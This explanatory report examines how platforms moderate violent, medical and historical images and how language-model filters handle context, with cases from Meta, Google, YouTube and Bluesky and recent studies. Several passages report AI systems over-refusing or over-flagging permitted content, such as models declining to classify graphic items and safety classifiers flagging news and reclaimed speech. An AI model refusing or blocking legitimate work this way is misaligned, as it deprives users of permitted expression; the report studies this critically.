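Families of the dead do not all want footage removed. Meta removes images of a violent death if a relative asks and a death certificate, police record, media report or trusted organisation confirms the death. This protects families who do not want strangers to watch a relative die. However, the morgue video from Mashhad shows several bodies, and one family may want it removed while another is still searching for a missing relative. Meta's published rule does not settle such a conflict. Blurring individual faces on request would be fairer than removing the whole video, although a reviewer would have to do it carefully.

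Viewers who want less exposure have a weaker case for removal, because a warning screen gives them most of what they need. It also keeps relatives from coming across the footage without warning. In the Armenian case, many people who sent comments to the Board, including some from regions in conflict, favoured warning screens. The Board accepted that a screen would probably reduce the video's reach but still considered it proportionate.

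Whether an image needs a warning screen also depends on how much it shows. In *Video after Nigeria church attack* (2023), the Oversight Board overturned the removal of a video that showed dead and injured people at close range, with their faces visible, after a terrorist attack. It wanted the video placed behind a warning screen. In a case about a poem on the war in Ukraine, it decided that a photograph of a distant body, with no face visible, did not need one. A screen does not protect the people in the video, though, because anyone who clicks through can still see their faces.

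## Medical, educational and historical value

The educational value of an image, video or text is what people can learn from it, whether or not it is newsworthy or useful in court. For example, a photograph of a breast with an early sign of cancer may prompt someone to see a doctor in time. Medical pictures have educational value when they help a patient or doctor recognise an illness, and historical ones when they help people understand the past.

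Nudity, an injury or a hateful symbol such as a swastika usually triggers the removal of medical, educational and historical material. The material's value comes from its context, such as a label beside the picture, the lesson around a speech or a doctor's request for a photograph. A bare breast can appear in pornography or in a breast cancer screening campaign, and a film of Hitler speaking can be used in a history class or on a neo-Nazi channel.

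### Breast cancer and the nudity filter

In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a picture for Pink October, an international campaign on breast cancer. The picture combined eight photographs of symptoms with labels such as "ripples" and "wounds", and five of them showed uncovered female nipples. A classifier trained to find nudity removed the post, although Facebook's rules, which also covered Instagram, expressly allowed uncovered nipples in posts about breast cancer awareness.

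The Oversight Board's January 2021 decision, *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, attributes the mistaken removal of an Instagram post to software that failed to recognise the words "breast cancer", written in Portuguese at the top of the image. The post had no caption, so the only text indicating its purpose was in the image. The removal notice cited Instagram's guidelines, which mentioned mastectomy scars but not breast cancer awareness, so the user could not learn from it that the post was allowed.

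Facebook restored the post in December 2020, after the Board had selected the case and more than a month after the campaign had ended. The company then argued that the Board should drop the case. It also asked the Board to consider only the outcome, not whether a person or a machine had made the decision. The Board refused, partly because users are entitled to know why their posts are removed. It found that the rule treats male and female nipples differently, so inaccurate automation limits women's expression more than men's.

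In July 2021 Meta improved the software that looks for breast cancer context in text on Instagram, and it later reported a new classifier for health content. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that the improvements helped to send human reviewers 2,500 more posts that the system would previously have removed, between 25 February and 27 March 2023. For 21 March to 18 April, the company told the Board the figure was 1,000. The two periods are about equally long, so the monthly effect evidently varies a lot. Both figures include any posts that reviewers went on to remove, and neither shows how many health posts the filter still removed.

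Some removals continued, and in October and November 2024 fifteen users in eleven countries lost posts about breast cancer. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) describes six posts with drawings of symptoms, five with mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, and four in which people talked about their own illness. The last nine had hashtags about the disease or the campaign, a written clue that the Brazilian post lacked. Meta restored all fifteen after the Board asked about them. Meta's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) attributes the removals to an "initial review", which could mean review by software or by a person.

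Fifteen appeals that reached the Board are not a representative sample, so they cannot show whether the filter has become more accurate since 2020, but an audit could. In 2021 the Board advised Meta to continuously check a representative sample of automated removals, and in 2025 it considered that Meta had still not addressed this. Meta also declined to guarantee human review of every appeal against an automated nudity removal, saying that reviewers handle most appeals except when it is short of staff.

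The nudity rule also affects other groups unevenly. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* include a 2025 ruling on four images of partially nude Indigenous women. The Board overturned Meta in three cases.

### A father's photographs for the doctor

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen and painful. Mark, who gave reporters only his first name, photographed the swelling with his Android phone to track the problem. His wife arranged a video consultation for the next morning. A nurse asked for pictures in advance, so Mark's wife copied a few close-ups to her phone for the doctor. Mark's phone had also copied the photographs to Google's cloud storage. Two days later Google disabled his account for "harmful content" that might be illegal.

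The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) reports that a Google classifier flagged Mark's photographs. Google had developed it in 2018 to find previously unknown images of abuse. Under Google's procedure, a person then checks the flagged image. Google later said that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness, so people had evidently looked at the photographs and agreed with the software.

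Google reported Mark to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, as federal law requires when a company finds abuse images. Within a week the San Francisco police had warrants for everything in the account. Their investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He could not tell him by phone or email, because Google had cut off both when it closed Mark's account.

Mark lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs, including the record of his son's first years. Google was also his phone company, so he lost his number and could not receive security codes for other accounts. He appealed twice, the second time with the police report, and Google refused. Cassio, a father in Houston, lost his account a day after Mark did, over photographs that a paediatrician had requested. The police cleared him too. Neither man had regained his account when The New York Times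 published its report eighteen months later.

Rules against child abuse images allow almost no exceptions, for good reasons. A small child cannot consent to being pictured, as an adult can for a picture about breast cancer. A stated purpose is also a poor safeguard, since an abuser could claim that the pictures were for a doctor. In the Brazilian case, the Oversight Board accepted that the exceptions for consensual adult nudity do not extend to child abuse images, and that platforms may need automation to remove them quickly. It still wanted audits and the option to appeal to a human reviewer.

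The rules can therefore penalise people who act in good faith with a file that really is illegal. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes how Mark Russo, an app developer, uploaded a widely used AI training dataset to Google Drive without knowing that it contained child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Google suspended his accounts. Russo's report to a child safety organisation led to the dataset's removal, but he could not get into his accounts for months.

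The flag on Russo's file was correct, but the San Francisco father needed no exception, because his photographs were not abuse images. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor who writes about these crimes, agreed with the police that medical pictures do not count as abuse images. Strict rules therefore explain why Google quickly reported him, but not why it later refused to correct its error.

Google defended its refusal on other grounds, saying a later search of the account had found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark could no longer see the video, but thought it sounded like a morning with his wife and son. The police don't decide whom Google must serve, and a company has reason to be cautious about a child's safety. But the investigator had requested the whole account, so his conclusion was far better evidence than a reviewer's brief look at a few files.

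Nobody outside the companies knows how common such errors are. EFF cites a manual review in which LinkedIn confirmed only 31 of 75 accounts that it had reported to EU authorities in the second half of 2021 because files matched known abuse images. EFF also cites a Facebook study in which 75% of 150 reported accounts had sent images without malice, for instance out of outrage. That study is weak evidence that scanning misidentifies pictures, because it concerns motive, and a user who shares an abuse image out of outrage has still shared one. Official totals also contain some errors. The national reporting centre's count of more than 4,260 potential new child victims for 2021 included Mark's and Cassio's sons.

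### The napalm photograph

On 8 June 1972, Nick Ut photographed nine-year-old Kim Phuc running naked from a napalm attack in Vietnam. His employer, the Associated Press, at first objected to the nudity, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020). The picture later won a Pulitzer Prize.

In August 2016 the Norwegian writer Tom Egeland posted Nick Ut's photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam on Facebook, with six other photographs that he thought had changed the history of warfare. Facebook removed it and barred him from posting for 24 hours, KQED reports. When the newspaper *Aftenposten* posted the picture, Facebook's Hamburg office emailed a demand to take it down, and Facebook deleted the post before the editor had replied. The company then deleted the picture from the page of Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg. On 9 September it gave in and restored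 the image, weeks after removing Egeland's post and about two days after removing *Aftenposten*'s.

Hansen (2016), in *#DearMark*, an open letter from *Aftenposten*'s editor to Facebook's chief executive, warned against letting algorithms undermine editors' judgement, but people made the first decision. WAMC's *With 'Napalm Girl,' Facebook Humans (Not Algorithms) Struggle To Be Editor* (2016) reports that one person flagged the post and another, at Facebook, deleted it. The reviewer was probably following instructions. According to Toh (2016), in *Facebook Execs Feel the Heat of the Platform's Biggest Content Controversies*, two former employees said that Facebook's trainers had used this photograph as an example of what to remove because it showed a naked child in distress, photographed without her consent. But Kim Phuc herself had criticised Facebook for banning it.

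The Local's *Norway uproar gets Facebook to stop censoring iconic photo* (2016) reports that Facebook said a picture of a naked child might count as child pornography in some countries. DW's *Facebook reverses 'napalm girl' decision* (2016) quotes the company's reason for lifting its ban on the photo, which was that it was an "iconic image of historical importance". That reason protects only pictures that are already famous. Hansen asked whether Facebook would also block pictures of naked children hit by barrel bombs or nerve gas in a new war. Norway's prime minister reposted the napalm photo, but new pictures start out unknown and without that kind of support.

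### Nazi speeches in the classroom

In early June 2019 YouTube banned videos that promote or glorify Nazi ideology and removed thousands of videos and channels. The same day, Scott Allsop, who taught history at a British school in Romania, received an email saying YouTube had permanently suspended his channel for hate speech. His revision videos included a speech Hitler gave after becoming chancellor and footage of Joseph Goebbels talking about propaganda. Roberts's *Teacher's GCSE history videos banned over 'hate speech'* reports that Allsop appealed and had his channel back within about a day. The Times of Israel's *YouTube's new policy blocks history teachers from uploading Hitler archive clips* reports that another British teacher, Richard Jones-Nerzic, found that some of his documentary clips had warnings and others were gone.

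Allsop assumed that an algorithm had found his videos. YouTube said that people reviewed every video it took down in the sweep, according to *How YouTube Erased History in its Battle Against White Supremacy* (Dwoskin, 2019). Both may be right, since software could have picked out the videos for people to check. If YouTube's statement is accurate, its reviewers approved the removal of history lessons.

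YouTube's announcement made some allowance for context, such as in videos that aim to condemn or expose hate. An archive clip without commentary does neither by itself, because the teacher explains it in class. The company answered that uploaders must supply the context or lose the video. That is a reasonable demand for a film that neo-Nazis also post, and a teacher can easily add an introduction. But an introduction can interfere with a lesson that depends on students judging unedited propaganda for themselves. Allsop supported the crackdown, but said teachers had to show real examples of such rhetoric to warn against it.

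Within about a week, YouTube reinstated some of the videos, including one from the Southern Poverty Law Center, a US group that campaigns against extremists and had lobbied for tougher rules.

### Portraits from Auschwitz

The Auschwitz Museum in Poland regularly posts portraits and short biographies of people the Nazis imprisoned there. On 12 April 2024 it announced that Facebook had flagged 21 of these posts at once. According to the AI Incident Database, Facebook classed a post about Ida Mullerová, a Czech Jewish woman who died in the camp, as sexual solicitation, and one about Berek Anataba, a Polish Jewish man, as bullying and harassment.

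Meta apologised five days later. It said it had sent the notices by mistake and had never reduced the posts' reach, according to Notes from Poland's *Facebook apologises for flagging Auschwitz Museum's posts as violating community standards* (2024). The museum maintained that Facebook had removed one post, about Jewish children from an orphanage in Izieu, France, and had allowed no appeal. Meta did not say whether software or a person was at fault.

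Poland's digital affairs minister called the episode an illustration of the problems with automated moderation. The OECD's *Facebook AI Moderation Wrongly Censors Auschwitz Memorial Posts* (2024), an entry in its log of AI incidents, treats Meta's apology as confirmation that an AI system caused the harm, but the apology confirms only that something went wrong. The range of labels does suggest a technical fault, since even a tired reviewer would be unlikely to find solicitation, bullying and hate speech in 21 similar tributes. But a fault in sending notices would explain the labels at least as well as a classifier that misread the portraits. Neither explanation accounts for the Izieu post if the museum is right that Facebook removed it.

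Holocaust educators had already faced a similar problem in 2018, when Facebook removed a post by the Anne Frank Center for Mutual Respect in New York that included a photograph of emaciated Jewish children, according to The Forward's *Social media companies say they ban Holocaust denial*.

### Men in chains

On 11 June 2020 Australia's prime minister, Scott Morrison, said that there had been no slavery in Australia. In response, a Facebook user posted a photograph from the 1890s, held by the State Library of Western Australia, of Aboriginal men chained together by their necks. Facebook removed it for nudity and restricted the user's account, though the picture shows no genitals. A company spokeswoman said that the removal was automated and a mistake, according to Fox News. This is the only one of the four historical cases in which the company confirmed that a filter made the decision.

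Facebook restored the post a day later, after Guardian Australia asked about it. The newspaper then published a story about the error with the same photograph, and Facebook blocked people who tried to share it, banning some for up to 30 days. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020) on the incident reports that the blocks lasted until 15 June, after the newspaper had complained again.

Facebook had corrected its decision on one post but had not changed how the filter classified the picture. It could have put the photograph on a list of images to leave up, as Meta later did with the Al-Shifa video. Users appealed only a small share of removals for nudity or sexual activity, as they did for graphic violence. In the first three months of that year, Facebook removed 39.5 million pieces of content under its nudity and sexual activity rule, received 2.5 million appeals and reversed 613,000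 removals.

### Three kinds of value compared

Evidentiary, journalistic and educational value can call for different treatment of the same file.

| | Evidentiary value | Journalistic value | Educational value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges it | Investigators and courts | Editors and the public | Teachers, doctors, museums and archivists |
| When it is known | Often years after upload | At once, and it usually fades within days | Usually at once, if the setting is known, and it can last for generations |
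| Whether it needs public display | No, a secure copy is enough, though display can bring in witnesses | Yes, and quickly | It needs an audience, which may be the public, a class or one doctor |
| What a wrongful removal costs | Proof, if no usable copy survives | A public that learns too late | A missed lesson, warning or diagnosis |

When a platform closes an account, the user can also lose a whole archive. In July 2026 the artist Emma Shapiro started a legal case against Meta for deleting her Instagram account. Dawson (2026), in *Artist starts legal case against Meta for deleting her Instagram account*, reports that she and her lawyers are fighting the loss of her "artistic archive" as well as her audience.

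The photograph of the chained men has all three kinds of value. Facebook's error did little harm to its value as teaching material, because the library still had the picture and a teacher could use it the following week. Its news value was easier to lose. The picture had been history for more than a century and became news when Morrison spoke, so journalistic value can revive. Morrison retracted the remark a day later, but Facebook kept blocking the newspaper's story for three more days, and its correction came too late for much of the debate.

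The picture's value as evidence depends on facts missing from the post. An official inquiry into forced labour would need to know who the men were, who chained them and why. The user's caption described the life of "a Kanaka worker", a term for Pacific Islanders brought to Australia as labourers, but the men in the picture are Aboriginal. An investigator would therefore use the library's records and lose nothing through the post's removal.

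## Teaching a filter to recognise context

Context means the facts outside the image that determine whether a post breaks a rule, including the caption, the sound, the speaker, the account's history, the place, and other uploads of the same event. The photograph of the chained men was more than a century old when a prime minister's remark made it part of a political argument, though the picture itself had not changed.

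Some of these facts reach the platform with the upload, and a filter has to infer the rest.

| Context | What the platform holds | What a filter must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | The text | Whether the writer means it |
| Sound | The audio track | Whether a voice is boasting, mourning or reporting |
| Speaker | The account's name, biography and stated country | Whether the person is who the account claims |
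| Account history | Earlier posts and penalties | Whether this post resembles the earlier ones in purpose |
| Place | Sometimes coordinates in the file | Where the camera was, if the coordinates are missing |
| Other uploads | Every other film of the event on the platform | Which films show the same event |
| Intent | Nothing direct | All of it |

A platform may have all this information and still give its filter almost none of it. Bluesky, a social network, sends images to a commercial classifier called Hive, which returns 128 scores. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bluesky's software compares some of these scores with fixed thresholds. Its label for graphic media depends on the scores for heavy bleeding, human corpses and hanging, which do not change if a caption names the dead and condemns the killers.

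Giving the filter more context has drawbacks too. If it relies on account history, it will favour a newsroom with ten years of reports over a resident whose first upload shows an air strike. The BBC's dummy accounts, which had no record of journalism, would have looked at least as suspicious as that resident's.

### Matched pairs

One way to make a classifier use captions is to train it on pairs of posts with the same footage but different captions and labels. Suppose a film shows kidnappers driving a hostage away. The training set contains it once with a caption praising the kidnappers, labelled as a violation, and once with a caption condemning them, labelled as permitted. A model that looks only at the film must give both copies the same score, so it can label both correctly only by using the caption.

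Ordinary training data rarely forces a model to use context. If 95% of the labelled hostage films are propaganda, a model that classifies them all as propaganda without using their captions is right 95% of the time, and using the captions can improve its accuracy by at most five percentage points.

A model trained on pairs can also learn the wrong distinction. If all the praise is in Arabic and all the condemnation in English, the model can get every pair right by recognising the language, and it will then remove posts by Arabic-speaking witnesses. The training set therefore needs both praise and condemnation in each language, with similar lengths and hashtags. It also needs captions that give only a place and a date, and its builders have to decide how to label those.

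Text researchers already have something close to matched pairs. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 1,826 pairs, each made up of a harmful statement and a reply that rejects it. On average, the statement and reply shared a run of more than three words. The same design would work for training.

A training set of war films would be harder to assemble, because half of it would be propaganda that the law may forbid people to collect. In *VMODA*, a study of image moderation, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025) name legal restrictions as one reason varied training samples are scarce. Platforms have an advantage because they already hold the films they removed and the captions posted with them.

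### Written rules and worked examples

A platform that uses a language model can describe the relevant context in the rule itself. *Advancing Content Moderation* (AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues, 2024) found that these models were good at recognising violence and outperformed older tools on text, images and video. Applying the exceptions that protect documentation is harder.

Majumdar and colleagues compared two ways of teaching a model a platform's policy. One was to give it the written rules, and the other was to show it past decisions. They collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts from March to December 2025 and built a test set of 4,000:

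- 1,000 random posts
- 1,000 posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled as harmful
- 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones
- 1,000 posts from verified organisations, such as news media, universities and charities

Two of the researchers judged every post against Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled most of their disagreements. They counted journalism as safe.

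The models received Bluesky's policy of about 3,000 words as the written rules, and ten past decisions for each label plus ten safe posts as the worked examples. The table shows how two Google models, the commercial Gemini 3.5 and the freely downloadable Gemma 4, did on the random posts. Precision is the share of flagged posts that broke a rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flagged. F1 combines the two into one score between 0 and 1.

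| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.5, written rules | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5, worked examples | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4, written rules | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4, worked examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |

Gemini's F1 score was nearly three times that of Bluesky's system, but the two made about the same number of mistakes. The researchers judged 2.7% of the random posts to be violations, or about 27 in 1,000. At the rates in the table, Gemini with written rules finds 18 of them, misses 9 and wrongly flags about 15 permitted posts. Bluesky's system finds 3, misses 24 and wrongly flags none. Gemini's F1 is higher because it finds more violations for about the same number of mistakes. Bluesky's system is better for someone whose permitted post is among the 15. The sample contained so few violations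 that a handful of posts could shift these rates.

When the models were given only the labels' names and short definitions, they flagged far more posts than the researchers did. Adding each rule's scope and exceptions roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%. This is encouraging for documentation because it suggests that clearer rules can reduce wrongful flags. However, a model cannot apply an exception that is missing from the policy, as is the case with Meta's clause on videos of the worst injuries.

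Typical violations worked best as examples. When the researchers picked the past violations most similar to the post under review, the models flagged too much, probably because the similar examples were all violations. The closest precedent for a resident's film of a bombing may well be a propaganda film, so a model given only removed posts as examples will tend to remove the resident's film too. To avoid this, the examples would also have to include similar posts that the platform allowed. Adding examples also slowed Gemma down by a factor of about 6.5.

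Specialised models for screening chatbot conversations did worse than general ones. The researchers had judged all the posts from verified organisations safe, but Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged 15% of them when using its own categories. With Bluesky's policy it still flagged 4%, compared with 2% for the general model Meta built it from. Gemini 3.5 with the written rules flagged none.

The test covered little of the context in the table at the start of this section. It used text and still images, but no video, sound, conversation threads or account information. The same policy also did not always lead to the same decision. When Gemma and another model disagreed, two researchers judged which had made the better decision, but they agreed with each other only slightly more often than expected by chance.

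### Rules with exceptions

Exceptions are hard for models even when the policy states them clearly. In *SafePyramid* (June 2026), Zhang, He and colleagues at the University of Melbourne and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, tested this with 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots. Language models wrote the conversations and three policies for each. The model under test had to name every rule that a conversation broke, usually five to seven.

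At the easiest level, each rule applied independently. At the next level, an exception could cancel a violation, and an extra condition could turn an allowed answer into a violation. The hardest level used invented concepts, so that a model could not rely on what it had learned in training. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had the best overall score for matching the correct rules, identified exactly the right set of rules in 54.0% of cases at the easiest level, 35.3% at the next and 12.9% at the hardest.

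The fall from 54.0% to 35.3% is relevant because platforms protect documentation mainly through exceptions. However, a platform may only need to decide whether a post can stay up, which is easier than naming every broken rule, and newer models may do better. Asking about one rule at a time, with the related exceptions already attached, raised GPT-5.5's score at the middle level from 35.3% to 51.5%. A platform could likewise ask separately whether a video shows a severe injury, whether its caption condemns the act and whether an exception applies.

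The mistakes also resemble those in moderation. GPT-5.5 sometimes mistook a claim that the chatbot had attributed to someone else, or denied, for the chatbot's own view. At the middle level, models often applied an exception because one phrase resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out. A filter with that weakness might allow a propaganda film because its caption contains the word "documentary".

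Models also refused to answer, and GPT-5.5 did so in 7.9% of cases. Zhang and colleagues left refusals out of the scores. Bao and colleagues had seen the same problem with images when they asked a model whether a picture broke a rule against pornography and it declined to answer yes or no. Developers train models to avoid disturbing material, so refusals may be most common for the most graphic war footage. A platform must decide in advance how to handle refusals. If it treats them as violations, it will remove footage that no system has assessed.

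### Use and mention

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. Similarly, a post that calls a group greedy uses a stereotype, while a reply that the charge goes back to the Middle Ages mentions it, though both may contain the same phrase.

Gligorić and colleagues tested whether models could distinguish using harmful language from mentioning it. GPT-4, the best model in their test, mistook 20% of replies to hate speech for hate speech in use. When the researchers asked it directly whether a reply was hateful, it wrongly flagged 8.9%. Across hate speech and misinformation, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies where it had confused use with mention, compared with 4.5% of the others.

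Among replies to misinformation, GPT-4 flagged 25% of those that contained verbatim quotes and about 10% of the rest. It flagged replies with strong words such as "fake" or "lies" less often than calm corrections. This is a problem for people who document wars, because the most useful caption for an investigator soberly gives a place, a date and a number of dead, without any condemnation for a model to detect.

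The researchers then changed the prompt. They defined use and mention, told the model that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, added examples, and asked it to reason step by step. With the new prompt, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 1.6% of replies to hate speech, down from 8.9%, but it caught 77.6% of real hate speech, down from 80.0%. For misinformation, it wrongly flagged 4.2% of replies, down from 10.2%, and caught 89.6% of real misinformation, down from 92.0%.

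The distinction also applies to film. A killer who posts his own video uses it, while a journalist who posts it to expose him mentions it. But a film has no quotation marks, so the signs of a mention are in the caption, a voice-over or a broadcaster's logo. Gligorić and colleagues tested only text, on models from 2024 or earlier, so their experiments cannot show how often a model would recognise that a film is being quoted.

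Later work found that better prompts have limits. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) examined 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the insulted groups have reclaimed as terms of pride or friendship. At least five annotators from the relevant community had judged each post. Eight language-model systems agreed with the annotators little more often than expected by chance, and sometimes less. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

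Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use helped some models and made others worse. The largest gain was for Google's ShieldGemma, whose F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Much of that gain came from the model becoming more lenient overall, since its average violation score fell for both reclaimed and derogatory posts. The models also repeated the wording of the definitions when they explained their decisions, whatever they decided, so an explanation that cites an exception is weak evidence that the model applied it properly.

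The two studies probably differ because the text does not always contain the context a filter needs. A reply that rejects a stereotype contains the rejection, so a better prompt can direct the model to it. Whether a slur is reclaimed depends on who is speaking, which the words may not reveal. The annotators also had an advantage because they were told to suppose that the author belonged to the group. A war video with a condemning caption resembles the reply, while one without a caption resembles the slur, and rewording the rule cannot supply the missing context.

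Some image filters instead break the rule into visible features. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) separates real from fictional graphic violence and exempts regulated combat sports, distinctions that can often be made from the picture. But its category for visuals that promote terrorism lists execution scenes as an example, so a picture of the act counts as evidence of promotion. A news photograph of an execution would fall into this category unless another part of the policy exempted the post.

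### What each mistake costs

All of these methods leave some uncertainty, so the platform needs a rule for acting on it. Let p be the probability that a post breaks the rules, C_wrong the cost of removing a permitted post and C_miss the cost of leaving up a violating one. If the platform removes the post, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_wrong. If it leaves the post up, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Removal is the cheaper choice when

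p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_wrong,

which rearranges to

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss).

If a wrongful removal and a missed violation are equally harmful, the platform should remove a post when p, the estimated probability that it breaks the rules, exceeds 0.5. If a wrongful removal is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. If a missed violation is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 0.1.

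Which system is better can also depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Per 1,000 random posts, Gemini made 15 wrongful flags and 9 misses, while Bluesky's system made 24 misses and no wrongful flags, so the two tie if every mistake is equally harmful. If each wrongful flag leads to a removal and is nine times as harmful as a miss, Gemini's weighted total is 144 and Bluesky's is 24. If a miss is nine times as harmful, Gemini's total is 96 and Bluesky's is 216. A platform could also make Gemini more cautious, which would change both of its counts.

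The formula works only if p is a true probability, meaning that nine in ten posts with a p of 0.9 break the rule. A classifier's raw score may not have this property, and even a well-adjusted score loses it when the mix of posts changes. Suppose violating videos receive a certain score nine times as often as permitted ones. If the two kinds are equally common, a video with that score has a 0.9 probability of breaking the rule. But after an attack there may be five pieces of documentation for each piece of propaganda, as in the earlier example, which makes the odds 9 to 5 and the probability only 0.64.

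To keep removing only posts with a probability of violation above 0.9, a platform would have to require a higher score in a crisis. Meta instead lowered its thresholds in 2023. In this example, lowering the required score is justified only if a missed violation has become more than five times as harmful, relative to a wrongful removal, as it was before the attack.

### More outcomes than two

A platform can also cover a post with a warning screen, send it to a person, or remove it and keep a copy. Here is an example with invented costs:

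| Action | Cost if the post is permitted | Cost if it breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it up | 0 | 10 |
| Add a warning screen | 2 | 4 |
| Remove it | 90 | 0 |

Without the screen, the threshold for removal is 0.9, as before. With it, the platform does best to leave posts alone below a probability of 0.25, cover them between 0.25 and about 0.96, and remove them above that. Some videos it would have removed now stay up behind a screen, and many it would have left uncovered are now covered.

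The screen helps in this example because it more than halves the harm of a violating post. That is plausible when the harm is shock at an injury, but much less so for a call to kill, since a person who wants to act on it will click through. If the screen did not reduce the harm, it would never be worth using, and the platform would again have to choose between leaving the post up and removing it. Warning screens therefore suit graphic documentation better than incitement.

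With human review, software can find violence and a person can judge its purpose. *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026) describes systems that decide whether a clip needs human review but do not infer intent. This approach depends on having enough reviewers. After an attack the queue grows, and a news video may wait for days.

Keeping a copy of removed material makes a wrongful removal less harmful. If the harm fell from nine times that of a missed violation to four times, the threshold for removal would fall from 0.9 to 0.8, and the platform could justify removing more. But the copy preserves only the material's value as evidence, so a company that considered only that value would remove too much news.

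### Who sets the costs

In practice the company decides how much weight to give each kind of error, often without stating it. A threshold of 0.6 implies that a wrongful removal is 1.5 times as bad as a miss, whether or not anyone at the company has thought about it that way. Labelling instructions can have the same effect. If labellers must mark doubtful videos as violations, the model learns that preference, and the threshold doesn't reveal it.

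A platform that persistently ignores EU removal orders risks a heavy fine, but when it wrongly removes a resident's film, most of the loss falls on the resident, a court or the public. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore set a lower threshold for removal than one that considers everyone's.

The research papers mostly leave moderation policy open. *HarmVideoBench* (2026), a test set for harmful video, acknowledges that its labels may reflect assumptions about "acceptable risk" and culture, and describes itself as a research tool, not a moderation policy. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a paper on hate speech models, argues that communities should decide moderation policy and models should only recommend decisions.

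War footage affects the residents who film it, the families of the people it shows, the people threatened by propaganda, and distant viewers, and these groups may disagree about it. For each rule, the company could publish the ratio it assumes between the harm of wrongly removing a post and the harm of wrongly leaving one up, so that these groups could challenge that ratio. This would be better than a vote among the platform's users, which would give most weight to distant viewers, who have the least at stake. The Oversight Board came close to setting such a ratio when it rejected erring towards removal for graphic footage that raises awareness of possible war crimes, but it did not give a number.

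### Meta's move to language models

The largest known test of these methods is taking place on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) announced a gradual move to more advanced AI systems. Meta said it would deploy a system only after that system had consistently outperformed existing methods in tests. People would still write the rules and make the most consequential decisions, such as final rulings on appeals against account closures.

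By summer, language models had replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Meta wanted them to handle 90% of moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) also gives a figure of half, citing Axios. The 90% in heise's account refers to tasks, not to staff as in Hutchinson's headline.

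In Meta's internal tests, the language models made 13% fewer errors on average than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Wrongful removals could still have risen. For example, if reviewers missed 60 violations and wrongly removed 40 posts, a model that missed 37 violations and wrongly removed 50 posts would make 13% fewer errors but remove 25% more permitted posts. Meta has not published the breakdown of errors that would rule this out.

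The more detailed figures cover other kinds of content, and no published figure covers war footage or graphic violence more generally. Meta reports that its systems found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and cut user reports of impersonated celebrities and other prominent people by 80%. These results make it plausible that the new systems are better at many tasks. But a fake celebrity account is a violation whatever its caption, while a film of a bombed street may or may not be one depending on context.

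According to heise, employees complained that Meta was introducing the models too fast, that the models blocked or hid harmless content, and that the company had too few measures of their performance. Meta rejected the criticism. It also denied informants' claims that the main purpose was to help pay for its investment in AI. Neither side has released data that would settle the dispute, and wanting to save money would not by itself make the models less accurate.

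The effect of the cuts may depend on where a user lives. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, from APC, a network of digital rights groups, notes that the 8,000 job cuts Meta announced in May 2026 included staff who worked on platform safety. It argues that enforcement was already inconsistent and appeals slow in poorer markets. Meta will have fewer staff to notice if a model performs worse in those markets.

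### What the training data leave out

Meta trained its language models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise. These are probably better labels than first decisions, because someone has reviewed the post a second time, but they still reflect reviewers' mistakes and gaps in the rules. If a rule bans videos of exposed organs whatever their purpose, and reviewers apply it correctly, the model will learn to ignore the purpose of such videos.

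Such mistakes can be common. Majumdar and colleagues judged that about 16% of the posts Bluesky's moderation service had labelled as harmful broke none of the definitions. They took their worked examples from these same labels. Bao and colleagues also found inconsistent or disputed labels in five widely used research image collections, and the maintainers of two had accepted corrections by the time the paper came out.

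Removing footage also leaves a less visible gap in training data. A researcher who collects videos from public platforms finds only those the filters left up, and the most graphic documentation is the least likely to be among them. The violent footage in the collection may therefore come mostly from fiction or older news, while a resident's film of a recent strike is missing. A model cannot learn that such footage is permitted if its training data contain no permitted examples.

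When a filter wrongly removes a resident's video, the company may still have the file, but labelled as a violation. If the resident never appeals, the record shows a violation that nobody disputed. If the company trains its next model on that record, the model will give similar videos higher scores, remove more of them and produce more undisputed violations. To break this cycle, the company would have to draw a random sample from its removals, have people who know the conflict and the language judge them again, and train on the corrected labels, all before it erased the files.

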